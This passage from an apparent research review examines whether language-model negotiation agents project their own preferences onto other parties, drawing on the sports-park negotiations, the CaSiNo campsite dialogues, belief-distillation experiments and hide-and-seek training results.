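The paper lists every party's true scores, so we can also calculate how accurate two crude guesses would have been. One gives every option 10 points for every party. The other copies SportCo's own scores, which is full projection. The calculation assumes that the published errors are averages over all 19 options.

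| Party | Offers and words | Offers only | Direct estimate | 10 points for everything | Copy of SportCo's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayor | 159 | 112 | 167 | 125 | 71 |
| Neighbouring cities | 217 | 232 | 238 | 262 | 479 |
| Union | 120 | 155 | 185 | 175 | 226 |
| Tourism department | 99 | 120 | 96 | 115 | 151 |
| Environmental group | 201 | 324 | 129 | 269 | 508 |
| Average | 159 | 189 | 163 | 189 | 287 |

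The mayor and SportCo want similar things on four of the five issues, so copying SportCo's own preferences would have been the best way to estimate the mayor's. It would have been the worst way to estimate every other party's. An agent that projects would therefore seem to estimate preferences very well if it were tested only in talks with the mayor.

Squared error on points is evidently a poor guide to whether an estimate helps parties agree. Giving every option 10 points does as well on this measure as tracking offers, although it contains no information about what anyone wants, yet tracking offers raised agreement a lot. The direct estimates had nearly the same error as the full method, but negotiations in which all parties wrote them ended in full agreement about half as often as those using the full method. To find a trade, an agent needs to identify which issues matter more to the other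 side, and it can do that even when its point estimates are far off.

The direct estimate did best on the environmental group, perhaps because GPT-4.1 could guess from the group's name that it cared about ecology. If so, the model was relying on a bias from training that happened to be right.

### Six possible orders at a campsite

The sports park had only one set of preferences. *CaSiNo* (Chawla, Ramirez and colleagues, 2021) provides a larger set of negotiations, in which 846 people played campsite neighbours dividing three packages each of food, water and firewood. The researchers randomly assigned each player an order of preference for the three items, with packages worth 5, 4 or 3 points accordingly. The players chatted in pairs and earned a bonus for each point. In all 1,030 conversations, each player's true order is known, and it is one of only six possible orders.

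In the sample conversation, one player ranks food first, firewood second and water third, but opens by asking for firewood and later says, "Water is a little important to us too though". Someone who took these statements at face value would get the ranking wrong. The two players still reached a good deal, worth a combined 41 points out of a possible 42.

Chawla, Lucas and colleagues (2022), in *Opponent Modeling in Negotiation Dialogues by Related Data Adaptation*, trained small language models to predict how the other player ranks the items, based on the conversation so far. The model gives each item a score between 0 and 1. Training penalizes the model unless the more important item of each pair scores at least 0.3 higher. For example, if food matters more than water and their scores are 0.6 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.2.

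They also added training material by turning the players' written reasons for wanting each item into short artificial conversations. They took negotiations over books, hats and balls from an older collection and replaced those words with food, water and firewood. A model trained only on this added material, without any real campsite conversations, found the exact order 39% of the time.

Cui and Lin (2026), in *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation*, compared those results with newer models. The figures in this table average predictions made after each of the other player's first five messages, with more weight on the earlier ones:

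| Predictor | Exact order | Top priority |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 16.6% | 34.0% |
| Word counts | 27.7% | 53.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, prompted | 37.3% | 63.0% |
| RoBERTa, trained (2022) | 48.7% | 70.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 53.8% | 76.2% |

RoBERTa has about 125 million parameters to the prompted model's 70 billion, yet training made it more accurate than the prompted model. The comparison is slightly uneven because Cui and Lin tested the prompted model on fewer conversations and from only one player's side. Meta released both Llama models in 2024, so the table doesn't show how well a current frontier model could do with a prompt.

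There is a limit to what anyone can learn from these conversations. Chawla and colleagues asked a human expert, one of the researchers, to predict the players' priority orders in 100 of them. After five messages she was right 75% of the time, compared with 66% for their best model. Players often began with small talk, and some discussed only their top priority.

### What a copying player would score

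The researchers chose both the orders and the pairings at random. A player who assumed that the other side had the same order would therefore score the same as a random guesser, getting the full order right one time in six (16.7%) and the top priority right a third of the time.

Overall accuracy therefore can't reveal projection in these data. An agent that copies its own order whenever it is unsure will score the same as one that guesses at random whenever it is unsure. Their scores differ only after the researcher separates pairs with the same order from the rest, because copying is always right in the first group and always wrong in the second.

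Chawla and colleagues made a similar comparison for a different purpose. Their best model identified the other side's exact priority order 68.8% of the time when the two sides' priorities left little room for trade, and 60.3% when they left more. In this game, the two sides have least to trade when their orders are the same. A projecting model would produce a difference in this direction, but the researchers offer another explanation, that players who want the same things compete harder and state their preferences more often. Accuracy also varied by several points between subsets of the data, so part of the gap may be noise.

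If copying explained the whole gap, the model would be copying its own side's order in only about 8% of cases. It never saw that order directly and would have to infer it from its own side's messages. Because players were paired at random, one player's priorities were no evidence about the other's, so the model had no reason to learn to copy. In the rule for justified projection, the correlation between the two players' priorities is zero.

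### Training a model to write down its beliefs

Cui and Lin mainly wanted to make an agent's beliefs visible. They first built a teacher, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that scores how well the conversation fits each of the six orders. A separate calculation turns the scores into probabilities and uses them to choose an offer. They then trained a student, another model of the same size, to imitate the teacher's output. At every turn the student writes six probabilities, then an action and a message.

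They graded the probabilities with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between each order's probability and its true value, 1 for the true order and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. An agent that gives all six orders the same probability scores 0.139, and one that is certain of a wrong order scores 0.333.

The teacher's Brier score was 0.085 and the student's was 0.114. The prompted 70B model scored 0.194, worse than if it had assigned equal probability to every order. Cui and Lin estimated its probabilities coarsely, by asking five times and counting the answers. Accuracy also doesn't guarantee well-calibrated confidence. A model they trained directly on the true orders picked the right one 45% of the time, but its Brier score was 0.163 because it was too confident when wrong.

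The teacher's success depends less on step-by-step Bayesian updating than its name suggests. When Cui and Lin had the model score only the newest message and updated the probabilities each time, the most probable preference order was right 13% of the time, below chance. The teacher worked only when the model reread the whole conversation at each turn. Konishi and colleagues updated round by round, but they used a fixed rule to turn signals into likelihoods. A language model's judgement of how well one message fits a set of preferences may be too unreliable to multiply many times.

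### Whether the student acts on its beliefs

Cui and Lin tested whether the student's actions depend on its stated beliefs by replacing its probabilities before it chose an action. The action changed in 1.5% of turns when they inserted complete certainty in the correct order, and in 1.8% when they inserted certainty in a wrong order.

These figures may understate the link, because most turns were ordinary conversation that involved no offer or decision. The larger figure is about 19 of 1,054 turns. Even if all of those were among the 181 turns that did involve an offer or a decision, the false belief would have changed only about one decision in ten. In those 181 turns, the student's action matched the best choice given its stated belief 42% of the time, whether the belief was right or wrong.

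The student seems to have learned to output the probabilities and the actions separately. If it projected its own preferences onto the other side when choosing actions, correcting the probabilities it writes would barely help. A developer could avoid this by feeding the probabilities into a separate program that selects the offer, as the teacher does.

### Where the agent's own payoffs can enter

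The methods differ in how much of the agent's own side they let into the estimate.

| Method | Route for the agent's own priorities |
|---|---|
| Bayesian, offers only (Konishi and colleagues) | The starting probabilities |
| Bayesian, offers and words (Konishi and colleagues) | The starting probabilities, and the agent's own messages in the chat history |
| Direct estimate by GPT-4.1 (Konishi and colleagues) | Unclear, since the paper doesn't give the prompt |
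| Trained RoBERTa (Chawla and colleagues) | The agent's own messages |
| Prompted 70B and trained 8B predictors (Cui and Lin) | The agent's own messages, and possibly a list of its priorities |
| Teacher (Cui and Lin) | The agent's own messages; its priorities enter the choice of offer |
| Student (Cui and Lin) | A list of its priorities in the prompt, and its own messages |

Konishi and colleagues don't state their starting probabilities. If they gave every profile the same one, as Cui and Lin's teacher does, the first route is ruled out.

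Their instructions for reading messages make it easier for the model's trained leanings to affect its estimates. The prompt contains the negotiation rules and the chat history, with no separate place for the agent's own payoffs. But it requires at least one signal for every party and instructs the model to include preferences it can infer "even if the agent did not directly mention them". If a party has revealed nothing, the model still has to report something, and it will probably fall back on what it expects such a party to want.

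The student is the best candidate for a payoff-swap test. A researcher could change the line in its prompt that lists its own priorities, keep the conversation the same, and compare the six probabilities before and after the change. Early turns, before the agent has stated any needs, would give the clearest result because the new priorities could not contradict its messages.

### Does training reduce projection?

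No training study appears to have measured projection before and after training. The closest, *Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026), examines whether a model that learns to beat an opponent also learns to understand it. In each round of a repeated hide-and-seek game, both players choose one of two places. The seeker scores a point if the choices match, and the hider scores if they differ. The opponents are programs, so the researchers know exactly what each one predicts and how likely it is to make each choice.

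Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from Alibaba, on examples of good moves. Against a program that models how its opponent learns, the model went from losing an average of 13.5 points over 50 rounds as seeker to winning 2.3. As hider, it cut its average loss from 14.4 points to 1.2. Another version, trained to write out its prediction before moving, also played better. But when they tested that version on recorded games, its predictions of the opponent's next move and its reports of what the opponent believed were both less accurate than always answering 50%.

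Training on the predictions themselves worked better. With a description of the opponent's type and settings, the model's squared error fell from 0.081 to 0.010. Much of this improvement depended on the description. When Xie and colleagues removed it, the error of a model trained this way rose from 0.012 to 0.052. After further training in which half the examples lacked the description, the error on games without one was about a third lower than after the same amount of training with the description always present.

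They also report results from reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards instead of examples. One model trained this way easily beat a simple program that repeats winning moves and switches after losing ones, roughly broke even against the more sophisticated program, and lost to GPT-5.4. Without a matching test from before the training, these results don't show how much the rewards contributed.

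The same thing could happen in negotiation. An agent rewarded for good leases might learn to always offer a 24-month term in exchange for lower rent, because most landlords accept. Its results would improve without it learning to read individual landlords, and it would do badly with one who wanted a short lease. Higher scores after training are therefore not evidence of less projection.

Other recent work on bargaining has the same gap. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes training OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b on dialogues that people preferred. Separately, it describes prompts that led agents to reason about a seller's hidden cost, which is closer to a reservation value than to priorities. In *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026), an agent simulates its opponent during repeated negotiations without training. The paper also mentions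 earlier reinforcement-learning methods that train an agent to predict the other side's behaviour alongside its main task. Training on this prediction task could discourage projection, since an agent that wrongly attributes its own priorities to others will often predict their moves badly.

What an agent learns about projection will depend on the counterparties it trains with. In the campsite data, an agent gains nothing by copying its own priority order, or by avoiding it, when it estimates the other side's. In the scenarios that Li and colleagues generated for their payoff-swap test, the two sides never had the same top priority. An agent trained on those scenarios would benefit from ruling out its own top priority as the other side's, and its estimates would then move away from its own payoffs when a researcher changed them. It would misjudge any counterparty who did share its top priority.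 A test of projection before and after training therefore needs some counterparties who resemble the agent more than those in its training did, and some who resemble it less.
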